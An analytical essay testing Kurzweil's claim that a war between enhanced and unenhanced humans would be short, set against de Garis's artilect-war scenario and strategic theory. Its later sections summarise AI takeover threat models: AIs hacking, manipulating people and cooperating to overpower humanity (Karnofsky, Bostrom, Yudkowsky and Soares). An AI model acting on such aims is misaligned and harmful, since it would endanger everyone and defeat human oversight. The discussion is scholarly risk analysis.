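# Kurzweil's claim that a war over machine intelligence would be short, and what it assumes

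## What Kurzweil said, and the war he was asked about

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has said that if people who extend their minds with technology ever fought people who do not, the side with the technology would win quickly and easily. He does not expect such a war to happen. He was replying to Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). De Garis predicts that humanity will divide over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human, and that late in this century the dispute will become a war that kills billions of people.

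Both men expect machines to pass human intelligence this century and people to put computing hardware into their own brains. They disagree about what people will do to each other as this happens.

Kurzweil is an engineer who developed a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, a flat-bed scanner and an early commercial speech recognition system. He began studying technological trends because he thought most inventors fail through bad timing. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimates that all human brains together can perform 10^26 operations a second, and that biology will not raise this much in fifty years. Machines then had about a millionth of that capacity, but their share was growing exponentially, and he expected machine capacity to overtake human capacity around 2030. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for the point, shortly before 2050, at which change becomes so fast that human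 history seems to rupture.

De Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, worked on evolvable hardware, which is electronic circuitry that a program improves by variation and selection instead of an engineer designing it. In Japan in the 1990s he tried to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons this way. In 2008 he was starting another at Xiamen University in China, with a budget of three million yuan over four years. De Garis was therefore working for one of the sides in the war he forecast. When Bruno Bayley of *Vice* raised this in an interview, de Garis replied that it would be tragic for humanity to stay at its "puny present level". He also told Bayley that building the machines might end in human extinction.

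### De Garis's scenario

De Garis calls such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He was already using the word in *What If AI Succeeds* (1989), where he called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". He published a book about the war in 2005. In 2008 he condensed it into a paper, *The Artilect War*, for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and that paper is the most convenient statement of the whole scenario.

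De Garis extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to the point where a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object could then store a trillion trillion (10^24) bits. If each atom can switch its state in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the object makes around 10^39 switches a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10^40. For the human brain, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron by 10 signals a second, and got 10^16 signals a second. On these figures, the hand-held device is a trillion trillion times faster than a brain. A machine the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 switches a second, making it 10^36 times faster than a brain.

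These figures count bit flips, which de Garis did not equate with intelligence. He noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 came close to his figure for the brain but were still nowhere near intelligent, and he looked to neuroscience for what was missing. His date was wrong too, since nobody in 2026 makes a hand-held device that stores a bit on every atom. But the political half of the story doesn't depend on the exponents, only on machines visibly gaining on people year after year until the public becomes afraid.

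De Garis thinks people will then sort themselves into camps. The Cosmists want to build artilects, and some of their motives are close to religious. They regard a human life of eighty years as puny in a universe billions of years old, and they see themselves as a stepping stone to something higher, as builders of gods. De Garis also expects artificial brains to be the world's largest industry, which alone would make it very hard to stop. And he expects the armed forces of China and the United States each to fear that the other will get ahead in intelligent soldier robots, so both defence ministries will adopt Cosmism whatever the public thinks.

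The Terrans want to stop artilects from being built, by force if necessary. Their main fear is that sufficiently advanced artilects will regard human beings as pests. De Garis adds a technical reason from his own field: artilects will be too complex to design, so engineers will have to evolve them, and nobody can predict how an evolved machine will behave. Parents are also horrified at the thought of their children turning into something alien, and Terrans resent Cosmists for risking other people's lives. In de Garis's account, the Terrans coldly calculate that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of human beings.

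The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains. Some of them hope this will prevent the war, because if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to object. De Garis does not believe this would work. He writes that to a Terran, an advanced Cyborg and an artilect are much the same thing. He gave Bayley the example of a newborn baby with a piece of computing matter, no bigger than a grain of sand, added to its brain. The grain would have about a billion times the brain's computing power, and the baby, de Garis said, would no longer be human. He expects Terrans to attack sooner as they meet more such people in daily life.

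De Garis cites votes he takes at the end of his talks as evidence that the camps would be large. He asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and the audience usually divides somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. This is weak evidence, because people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not representative of the public, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis himself remarks that most of the people voting, like him, are deeply torn, which makes them unlikely to fight for either side.

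In de Garis's scenario, molecular robots let neuroscientists work out how a whole brain functions, and engineers copy the results into household robots and other products, which get smarter every year. As the IQ gap between robots and their owners closes, the argument spreads from technical people to everyone else, and political parties form around the three positions. Somebody starts assassinating the chief executives of brain-building companies, and robot factories burn. Meanwhile, the Terrans have been organising. They take over the world government that de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century and begin a purge meant to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terran arguments closely and have their own weapons and forces, strike back, which starts the artilect war.

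The war de Garis describes is between people who disagree about what to build, and no artilect needs to fight in it. He told Bayley that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because he thinks people will see the problem coming and become alarmed before the machines get really smart.

De Garis's prediction depends on many steps, any of which may fail. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of the Human Race*, a short survey for the *Berkeley Scientific Journal*, Bryon Pavlacka (2012) found de Garis's reasoning understandable but much too specific. He pointed out that somebody might build an artilect before the people who would have become Terrans know that it can be done, a possibility de Garis leaves out. In that case, the debate, the Terran party and the war would not happen.

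### Where the billions come from

De Garis calls the result "gigadeath", a death toll in the billions that he extrapolated from past wars rather than from anything about artilects. He plotted the tolls of three major wars of the last two centuries: 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He then extended the curve to the late 21st century.

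He gives no formula, but the simplest one would be a constant rate of growth. Between the middle of the Napoleonic Wars and the middle of the Second World War, about 133 years, his toll grows by a factor of 50 to 100. The same rate over another 138 years, up to 2080, gives between 3 and 12 billion deaths, depending on which end of his range for the Second World War one uses. So "billions" does follow from his numbers. But the top of that range exceeds the population demographers expect in 2080, which suggests that extrapolating from three points is unreliable.

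De Garis also based his curve on only three wars and left out everything between them, including the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64), which historians usually put at 20 million deaths or more. A curve that included it would be almost flat from the 1860s to the First World War. Since 1945, no war has killed nearly as many people as his curve predicts. De Garis describes gigadeath as the characteristic toll of any major war late in this century, whatever its cause, so the figure is at best an estimate of how bad such a war would be, not how likely it is.

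Each of the three wars was a long struggle between coalitions that could do each other enormous damage. The forecast uses the numbers from those wars and also assumes that a war over machine intelligence would be the same kind of struggle. Kurzweil replied that it would not be.

### Kurzweil's remarks, in order of date

In the 2001 essay, years before his remarks about fighting unenhanced people, Kurzweil described those who refuse brain implants and want to stay biological. He thought they would hardly notice the Singularity. Machine intelligence would seem to them a set of friendly "transcendent servants" that look after all their needs, and doing so would take only a tiny fraction of the thinking done by the non-biological part of civilization. He already imagined an enormous gap between the two groups, but no fighting over it.

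Kurzweil and de Garis both appeared in *Human version 2.0* (2006), a fifty-minute film in the BBC science series *Horizon*, broadcast on BBC2 on 24 October. Much of it was about laboratory work: a rat that a computer steers by remote control, a monkey whose brain signals a researcher was trying to turn into the movements of a mechanical arm, and a paralysed teenager whose thoughts another researcher hoped to turn into speech. Kurzweil was optimistic in the film, while de Garis was full of dread. In *BBC abandons science*, a scathing review published in The Register that week, Andrew Orlowski describes de Garis asking how artilects will treat us, then slapping his own forearm and answering, "like mosquitos!"

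The film did include one violent man, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. The narrator said he had killed to prevent the storing of minds in machines, which would make him a sort of early Terran. Orlowski objected that Kaczynski's manifesto never mentions the Singularity or even alludes to a fusion of biology and technology. If Orlowski is right, the film's only real example of a killer on the Terran side was a poor fit.

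The BBC's website carried detailed interviews and let visitors vote on whether Kurzweil or de Garis had the better predictions, according to a viewer's blog post, *Human, Version 2.0 (BBC film)* (2008). De Garis refers readers of his paper to the programme for what he calls a clash of opinions. None of these accounts includes a remark by Kurzweil on how long a war would last. He may well have made one, on screen or in the longer interviews, but the wording has not been found, and the programme alone is not enough evidence to date the short-war claim to 2006.

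Kurzweil made the Amish comparison in 2009, on a panel at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York, where *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, premiered that spring. De Garis was in the audience. Kurzweil said a war between the two sides "would be like the U.S. fighting the Amish." The Amish are Christian communities who limit their use of modern technology and refuse military service. Kurzweil was presumably thinking of their technology rather than their pacifism, though the comparison involves both.

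Two years later, at a session in San Francisco, he made the same point more plainly, saying it would be "a very short war". As quoted, neither remark includes an estimate of how many days the war would last or how many people would die.

In San Francisco Kurzweil also said that he had already written this, but the passage has not been traced. The obvious place to look is the eighth chapter of his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and the people who want to halt them. There he discusses "relinquishment", the proposal to give up whole fields of technology. He argues that only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce it, and that even this would probably fail to avert the dangers, because research would go underground and the responsible people who build defences would lose access to their tools.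 He also discusses "fundamentalist humanism", his term for opposition to any change in what it means to be human, which is about the closest term in the book to de Garis's "Terrans". He writes that this opposition will fail too, because people will find treatments for suffering, disease and short lives irresistible.

So in these pages, the opponents of enhancement lose because of demand for it. The passage mentions no army and gives no estimate of how long anything would take. The 2001 essay where Kurzweil discusses the people who stay biological doesn't describe a war either. The lines he remembered may be elsewhere in the book or in one of his many other essays. Until somebody finds them, the short-war claim rests on what he said aloud in 2009 and 2011.

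### Who is fighting whom

The Amish line is neither a forecast of war nor a boast about what machines will do to humanity, though people who read it on its own can easily mistake it for either.

Kurzweil's main answer to de Garis is that such a war is unlikely. Pavlacka reports his reason as being that nearly everybody will be using the technology and there will not be many Terrans. In his aside about a short war, Kurzweil supposes for the sake of argument that the war happens, and disputes how it would go. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

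Kurzweil was speaking of a war between people, with the enhanced against the unenhanced, or the technological haves against the have-nots. Machines with aims of their own are not one of the sides. This follows from his use of the word "human" in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he counts the non-biological intelligence that grows out of our civilization as still human and expects the line between person and machine to disappear. In his terms, an enhanced population that defeats an unenhanced one is one part of humanity defeating another.

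Kurzweil is much less cheerful about hostile machines. The same book contains the warning that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". He ranks "unfriendly" AI as a more serious threat to human existence than runaway nanotechnology, and he concedes that nobody can yet devise a strategy that would guarantee an AI's values. If superintelligent machines turned on everyone, a quick victory for the more intelligent side would be a catastrophe. Quoting "a very short war" as his opinion of that case misrepresents both his claim and his tone.

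Kurzweil's two sides do not quite match de Garis's either. Enhanced people are roughly de Garis's Cyborgs, but nothing in de Garis's paper requires a Cosmist to have any machinery in the head. The Cosmists may be ordinary people with laboratories, money and friends in the defence ministry, fighting other ordinary people who have just seized a government. Kurzweil's comparison with the United States and the Amish does not fit that war well. It better fits a later war, about which de Garis hardly disagrees with him. De Garis writes that once artilects and Cyborgs have grown powerful enough, they will "easily defeat the humans", which is why his Terrans do not wait until then.

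## The argument in steps, and what it means to win quickly

Kurzweil gave his opinion of the war in a sentence or two and never laid out the reasoning behind it. The short-war claim seems to depend on five premises:

1. One side is far more intelligent than the other, or far better equipped.
2. This lead gives it power over its opponent in the things that decide a conflict.
3. It can exercise that power as physical force without suffering ruinous retaliation.
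4. The two sides are distinct, and the superior one acts together.
5. The war begins after the gap between them has opened.

If all five are true, the superior side should win quickly and easily. Kurzweil said some of this himself, and his readers have to supply the rest.

### What Kurzweil said and what he left out

The Amish comparison is about the capability gap, so the first premise is plainly Kurzweil's. He was arguing for the second, that a lead in intelligence brings military power, long before he mentioned the Amish. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, a column for librarians, Kurzweil (1993) wrote that computerized intelligence and communications were replacing geography, manpower and firepower as the foundations of military strength. His evidence was the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thought the American-led forces could have moved in any direction with the same result. He expected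 future weapons to fight each other in seconds or milliseconds, too fast for human reflexes, and the side with the better electronics and software to win. In *Robot wars*, Philip Ball (2005) asked him how warfare would change over fifty years, and he answered that machine intelligence applied to strategy, decisions and weapons would "characterize military power".

All of this supposes that the smarter side is smarter at the right things. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls these "crucial capabilities" and gives manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. An AI that was good enough at one of them could be dangerous without being superhuman at anything else, and how good it would have to be depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Needing only a few decisive skills helps the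 superior side, but it also helps the inferior side, which weakens the short-war claim. Sotala points out that someone of ordinary human intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

Kurzweil did not mention retaliation in his 2009 and 2011 remarks, at least as quoted. His earlier writing contains both the premise and some good reasons to doubt it. In the 1993 column he recalls a story from his childhood about a civilization that had outlawed war and settled its conflicts by chess. He imagines future societies doing something similar with fighting machines, perhaps in outer space. The society that loses its machine defenders then has "no choice but to submit to the victor". This is the closest he comes in these writings to explaining how the superior side wins. But in the same column he warns that nothing guarantees war will stay between weapons, and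 that some strategists will keep holding civilian populations hostage. He also worried about the tens of thousands of nuclear weapons left in the former Soviet Union.

Kurzweil told Ball that future conflicts would tend to be with smaller groups looking for vulnerabilities in "our technological infrastructure", and that a key struggle would be against people who want to keep things as they are or were, who sound a lot like Terrans. He also expected software to run in and around human bodies and brains, which would make its security a key strategic issue. An enemy could attack enhanced people through that software, but not unenhanced people. His remedy was to decentralize, because a bomber has fewer targets worth hitting if people meet online and draw power from small local sources. He conceded that an engineered virus was a new danger and that defences against it needed a higher priority.

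Kurzweil's comparison with the US Army and an Amish congregation assumes that the two sides are distinct. He did not say that enhanced people would act together, or when the war would begin, though the groups in his comparison have already grown very far apart. De Garis disagrees most directly about the timing, because his Terrans strike before the gap has grown that wide.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. At 95 percent each, the total is about 77 percent. These figures are not the probability of a short war, because the war could also be short for another reason, such as the weaker side falling apart by itself. The premises also support each other. If the gap is large enough, the superior side may be able to find and disable every weapon its opponent could retaliate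 with, and then the third premise follows from the first two. People who expect superior intelligence to win decisively mostly have a gap of that size in mind, while doubters tend to imagine a smaller one, or one in abilities that matter less in a fight.

### Four meanings of defeat

"Win" can mean several things in the argument's conclusion. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, distinguished the enemy's military power, country and will. He argued that the victor must reduce the army until it can no longer carry on the war, and must conquer the country because it could raise a new army. Even then, the war is not over until the government signs a peace or the people submit. He warned that fighting can break out again even while the victor fully occupies the country.

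Defeat in a war over machine intelligence could mean any of four things. The superior side may destroy the other's army, so that no organized force can oppose it. It may control the population, so that most people obey its rules most of the time. It may end all resistance, down to the last few people with a laboratory or a bomb. Or it may kill everyone on the other side, which is what de Garis's Terrans intend for the Cosmists and Cyborgs.

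These differ in how much they require from the losers. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling separated brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking what you want, and coercion means hurting people, or threatening to, until they give it to you. Brute force, he wrote, "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A trained fighter can knock a man out with a few blows, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until he walks. Destroying an army or exterminating a people takes only brute force. To govern people, the victor needs their cooperation, even if only to stay at home and not sabotage power lines. So a lead in weapons directly helps a side destroy an army or massacre a population, but only indirectly helps it rule people.

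Kurzweil's defenders have a good reply to this. Past conquerors needed the conquered as farmers, taxpayers and clerks, but a society whose machines do nearly all its work would need almost nothing from the unenhanced except that they stop attacking. Schelling lists disarming and confining people among the things force can do without their consent. The enhanced side could therefore settle for a modest victory. The Terrans would have to control everybody, everywhere, for good, because one surviving laboratory might still build an artilect. If the two sides were otherwise equal, this difference in aims would favour the enhanced.

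Kurzweil did not say which kind of defeat he had in mind, and the Amish comparison doesn't clarify this because the Amish have no army to destroy. Going by the 1993 column, he probably meant that the superior side destroys the other's ability to fight and the population then submits. But someone must be able to order the surrender. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes another passage of *Arms and Influence*, in which Schelling observed that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order its soldiers in the Pacific islands to surrender. An attacker that killed the enemy's leaders in the first minute might leave nobody who could give that order.

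### Quick and cheap

How long a war lasts depends on what counts as its end. The same war might last an afternoon if it ends when the weaker side's last organized unit is gone, or thirty years if it ends when the last saboteur gives up. Kurzweil's "very short war" is far more plausible by the first measure.

A war that lasts a day can also kill more people than one that lasts a decade, as nuclear weapons made obvious long ago. Schelling took it for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia, but thought it at best arguable that the United States could avoid devastation in return. He distinguished strength from the power to hurt. Two sides cannot both overpower each other, but both may be able to hurt each other, and one side's pain does little to reduce the other's. De Garis does not say how long his war would last, but he says a "quick reply" from the Cosmists would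 follow the Terrans' first strike, and he expects both sides to have the weapons of the late 21st century. A war that began like that could kill billions of people in a week.

A short war is therefore compatible with billions of deaths, but the word "easily" is harder to reconcile with them. A side that lost a billion of its own people would not have won easily, so most of the dead would have to be on the losing side or belong to neither. This is a particular problem for Kurzweil because he expects nearly everyone to adopt the technology. If the unenhanced are a small minority like the Amish, they do not number in the billions. An easy victory with billions of dead would require either something like the even split that de Garis sees in his lecture audiences or an enormous number of dead bystanders.

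### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Writers on AI call the strongest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition doesn't limit how long this may take or how much may be lost in the process.

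Whether a technology is enough to dominate the world depends on who else is around. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, notes that a technology good enough to do so in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, and may require that nobody can successfully attack the holder, now or later. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one participant proposed that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in the first year after it built the atomic bomb, because it could have attacked Soviet cities and made more bombs while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing and much of its army in 1941 and 1942, so losing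 a few cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have answered by overrunning the rest of Europe. Both assumed that the bombs could destroy cities, but they disagreed about whether that would have been enough for the United States to dominate the Soviet Union.

Sotala introduced a weaker term, "major strategic advantage", for a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An attacker that wrecked civilization and perished with it would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. Bostrom and Sotala both had AI systems in mind, but their definitions apply just as well to groups of people.

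Kurzweil's short-war claim is narrower than a claim of decisive advantage because it concerns beating only one opponent. The United States could defeat the Amish without coming any closer to dominating China. In de Garis's war, though, the two camps include most of humanity, so the winner might well end up dominating the world. Kurzweil's claim is also more demanding, because he said the win would be quick and easy, and Bostrom's definition of decisive advantage requires neither. A side with that advantage might take forty years to dominate the world, and might do it without fighting.

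*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", which is the current view closest to Kurzweil's claim. Its supporters expect the first state or company with superintelligent AI to be able to neutralize its rivals quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then to hold a position that no one can challenge. They use Bostrom's term for this, although his definition doesn't require the victory to be quick, the losses to be small or the position to be permanent. The paper contrasts them with people who expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting one actor prevail over all the others. This second group would reject the short-war claim either at the step from intelligence to power or at the step from power to safe use of force.

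Sotala's weaker term, "major strategic advantage", matters most for the losing side. Both sides can have such an advantage at once, although only one can end up dominating the world. If the unenhanced have one, they can kill ten million people or more even if they lose the war. The premise about retaliation therefore requires both that the enhanced have a decisive advantage and that the unenhanced either lack a major one or cannot use it in time.

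### Three invented wars

Suppose first that the enhanced side destroys every enemy unit within a week and never loses a battle. The population then refuses to cooperate, hiding workshops, sheltering saboteurs and killing officials, and after twenty years the occupiers go home. If destroying the army is what counts, the war was short, and Kurzweil's supporters could fairly point to the first week. But the enhanced side did not get what it fought for. Clausewitz held that a side must give up its aim once the effort exceeds what the aim is worth. *Coercion Theory* (2020) gives a similar explanation of the American failure in Vietnam, that North Vietnam made victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept. An occupier that can destroy any army but still leaves did not have a decisive strategic advantage, unless it could have stayed and chose not to.

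Suppose that in another war the enhanced side wins in a day. By evening the enemy's forces are gone and the survivors have surrendered, but that afternoon they destroyed the winner's ten largest cities. Kurzweil would be right that the war was "very short" but badly wrong that it was won "easily". The losers had a major strategic advantage, since they could do that much damage. Whether the winners had a decisive one depends on the definition. They met Bostrom's if they went on to dominate the world with what they had left, but nobody in the dominance school would recognize this as the easy victory they predict. De Garis could call this his artilect war, with fewer deaths than he forecast.

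In the last case, the enhanced side demonstrates what it can do and the unenhanced give in without a battle. Clausewitz wrote that when the sides are very unequal, a comparison of their strength can take the place of fighting, and the weaker side gives way at once. The winner may well have had a decisive strategic advantage, but this would not be an example of Kurzweil's short war, because his claim is about what happens if the two sides fight. It would be evidence for some of the claim's premises, above all that the gap was real and that the weaker side believed in it.

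It also suggests that unequal disputes that lead to war are unusual, since the weaker side in each had some reason not to give in. Clausewitz thought a poor chance of success was enough to make a side yield when its motives and passions were slight. De Garis's Terrans would have strong motives. He writes that recent wars were about the survival of countries, and this one would be about the survival of the human species. People who believed that might fight on at odds that would make an ordinary government ask for terms.

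## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

De Garis believes artilects would be overwhelmingly superior because he estimates that a hand-held one would be 10^24 times faster than a brain. That difference in speed does not establish either of the first two premises of the short-war claim, which concern intelligence and power.

### What 10^24 times the computing would buy

De Garis's wording shows where a step is missing. He writes that the machine would be godlike "if the artilect can be made intelligent", but in the abstract of the same paper he drops the condition and describes artilects as having "mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level".

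His estimate also compares unlike things. He counts a signal crossing from one neuron to another as one operation in the brain, but one atom changing its state as one operation in the artilect. Imitating one signal might take a thousand or a million of those changes. Even at a million changes per signal, the artilect would still be 10^18 times faster than a brain, so arguing about units is unlikely to reduce the factor to something modest.

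A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every continuation needs 35 times as many operations to look one half-move further ahead. With 10^24 times as much computing, it could look between fifteen and sixteen half-moves further, or about eight moves by each player. Good chess programs get further with a tiny fraction of that computing because they discard hopeless continuations early, a skill that a count of operations doesn't measure.

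The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the same point with data. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, computing power had grown exponentially but performance only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad asks what "intelligent" would mean here, and why an increase of that size should bring godlike powers. De Garis would have to answer the same questions about 10^24.

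But a linear gain can be decisive in a contest. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If each doubling of computing power added 50 points, a factor of 10^24, or about eighty doublings, would add 4,000 points. That would mean odds of ten billion to one if chess left room for that much improvement, but it probably doesn't, because perfect play by both sides seems to end in a draw. War is also a contest, so the short-war claim requires that war leave plenty of room for improvement and that the opponent improve more slowly. It doesn't require intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power.

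### The case for an enormous gap

Bostrom supplied some of the steps that de Garis left out. His book *Superintelligence* lists "cognitive superpowers", which the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky summarizes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). An AI that had them all could do its own research on building better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, quickly make a great deal of money, plan better than any human, and design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can overpower human armies. Unlike a ratio of processing speeds, each of these abilities could harm an opponent.

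The ability to improve AI matters most, because an AI that had only that one could use it to get the others. Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Once the AI does most of the design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is even faster, and mathematically intelligence can become infinite at a definite date. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

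Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue for the most lopsided result in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligent machine built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that people can know who would win without knowing how, just as an amateur playing the best chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves. The point about prediction is fair, but it assumes that a war is enough like chess, where luck plays no part and both players start with the same pieces. If the program started with only a king and two pawns, it would lose to a club player with a full set.

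Their war also differs from Kurzweil's because every human is on the losing side. If they are right about what such a machine could do, an enhanced population that controlled one should easily beat an unenhanced population, but they don't believe anyone would control it.

Thorstad doubts that intelligence will grow explosively for long enough to open such a gap. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending more money and adding people, while the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. Circuits also face limits set by heat, energy and the size of atoms. Fast growth also tends to stop. A well-known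 model from 1960 projected that the world's population would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity in 2026, but the population that year is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's fraction too. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an EA Forum digest of the paper, Bostrom inferred from Moore's law and better software that machine intelligence had been doubling every eighteen months, which would mean recalcitrance falls as systems improve. Thorstad answers that fifty years of hardware growth brought diminishing returns in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

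These objections count most against the idea of a sudden explosion. The short-war claim requires only a large gap by the time the war begins, and de Garis puts the war late in the century. Thorstad himself calculates that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At the same rate, it would multiply by more than 130 million between 2026 and 2080. He would presumably object that extending the curve that far is unjustified.

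Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend faster growth in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to support and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying as the strong one. Part of the dispute is about r, the number of times research output doubles when total research effort doubles once. AI systems that do their own research make faster and faster progress if r is above 1, and their progress slows if it is below 1. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader and the co-author discussed estimates of r for linear programming, a branch of optimization, that ranged from about 1.1 to 1.7 depending on the method. The 90 percent interval they discussed ran from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

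### Enough ordinary minds

Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that if somebody built it around 2036, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

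This workforce would be more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization on Earth over the internet.

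In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts a smaller population of faster minds. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train one model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million instances at thirty times human speed would do as much work in a day as ninety million people, so the two estimates are fairly close, though Amodei's is for nine years earlier. He adds that the response time of the physical world may slow the machines down.

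Karnofsky was writing about AIs that turn on humanity, and he assumes they cooperate with each other. But his arithmetic applies just as well to a war between people. If the enhanced owned the computers, they could be outnumbered ten to one and still have most of the scientists, programmers and planners. They would also need factories and weapons, but they would be far better equipped than their opponents even if no mind on their side were superhuman.

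A population of copies may be less useful than its size suggests. In the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a commenter objected that running two copies of one AI is not like hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. The co-author answered by imagining Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can copy at will. The copies bring no new ideas or training at first, but they can retrain, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company full of them to have all of Ava's blind spots and no one to notice them. This would be worse in a war, because an enemy who found one blind spot could exploit it against every copy at once.

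*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) offers a little evidence on how well AI systems perform when combined. It reports on a contest that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The pooled forecasts of the ten best bots almost matched those of a team of ten professionals, but the pooled forecasts of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. The extra bots were mostly worse forecasters than the top ten, not copies of the best one, so the result doesn't refute Karnofsky. But it does suggest that his argument needs a very large number of good AIs rather than mediocre ones.

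### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that the thing to measure is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in this sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

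They regard AI as one more tool of this kind, and see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, except in tasks where speed is decisive. A human chess player with a computer, for example, can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They expect few such tasks outside games. Where one exists, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. They also deny that a capable system must become powerful, because people can decide what to let it control.

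This weakens the case that a machine could defeat all of humanity, but it gives Kurzweil's claim some support, because his enhanced people are humans acting with the help of AI. If tools make people powerful, the side with better tools should win, and the contrast between modern humans and their ancestors with no technology is nearly the same as the Amish comparison. However, the argument works only against opponents who give up AI altogether. De Garis's Terrans object to artilects, but their creed doesn't stop them from planning their attack with ordinary AI systems. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people with good AI tools would not be far behind anything the other side could build.

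The essay deliberately leaves out military AI because of its classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", so using it to predict a war goes beyond its intended scope. The reactor example shows why this omission may have been wise, since an enemy, unlike a reactor, searches for weak points in the system that controls it. If fights between weapons last milliseconds, as Kurzweil expected in 1993, then a battle is closer to chess than to most office work, and a commander who insists on approving each shot will lose to one who doesn't.

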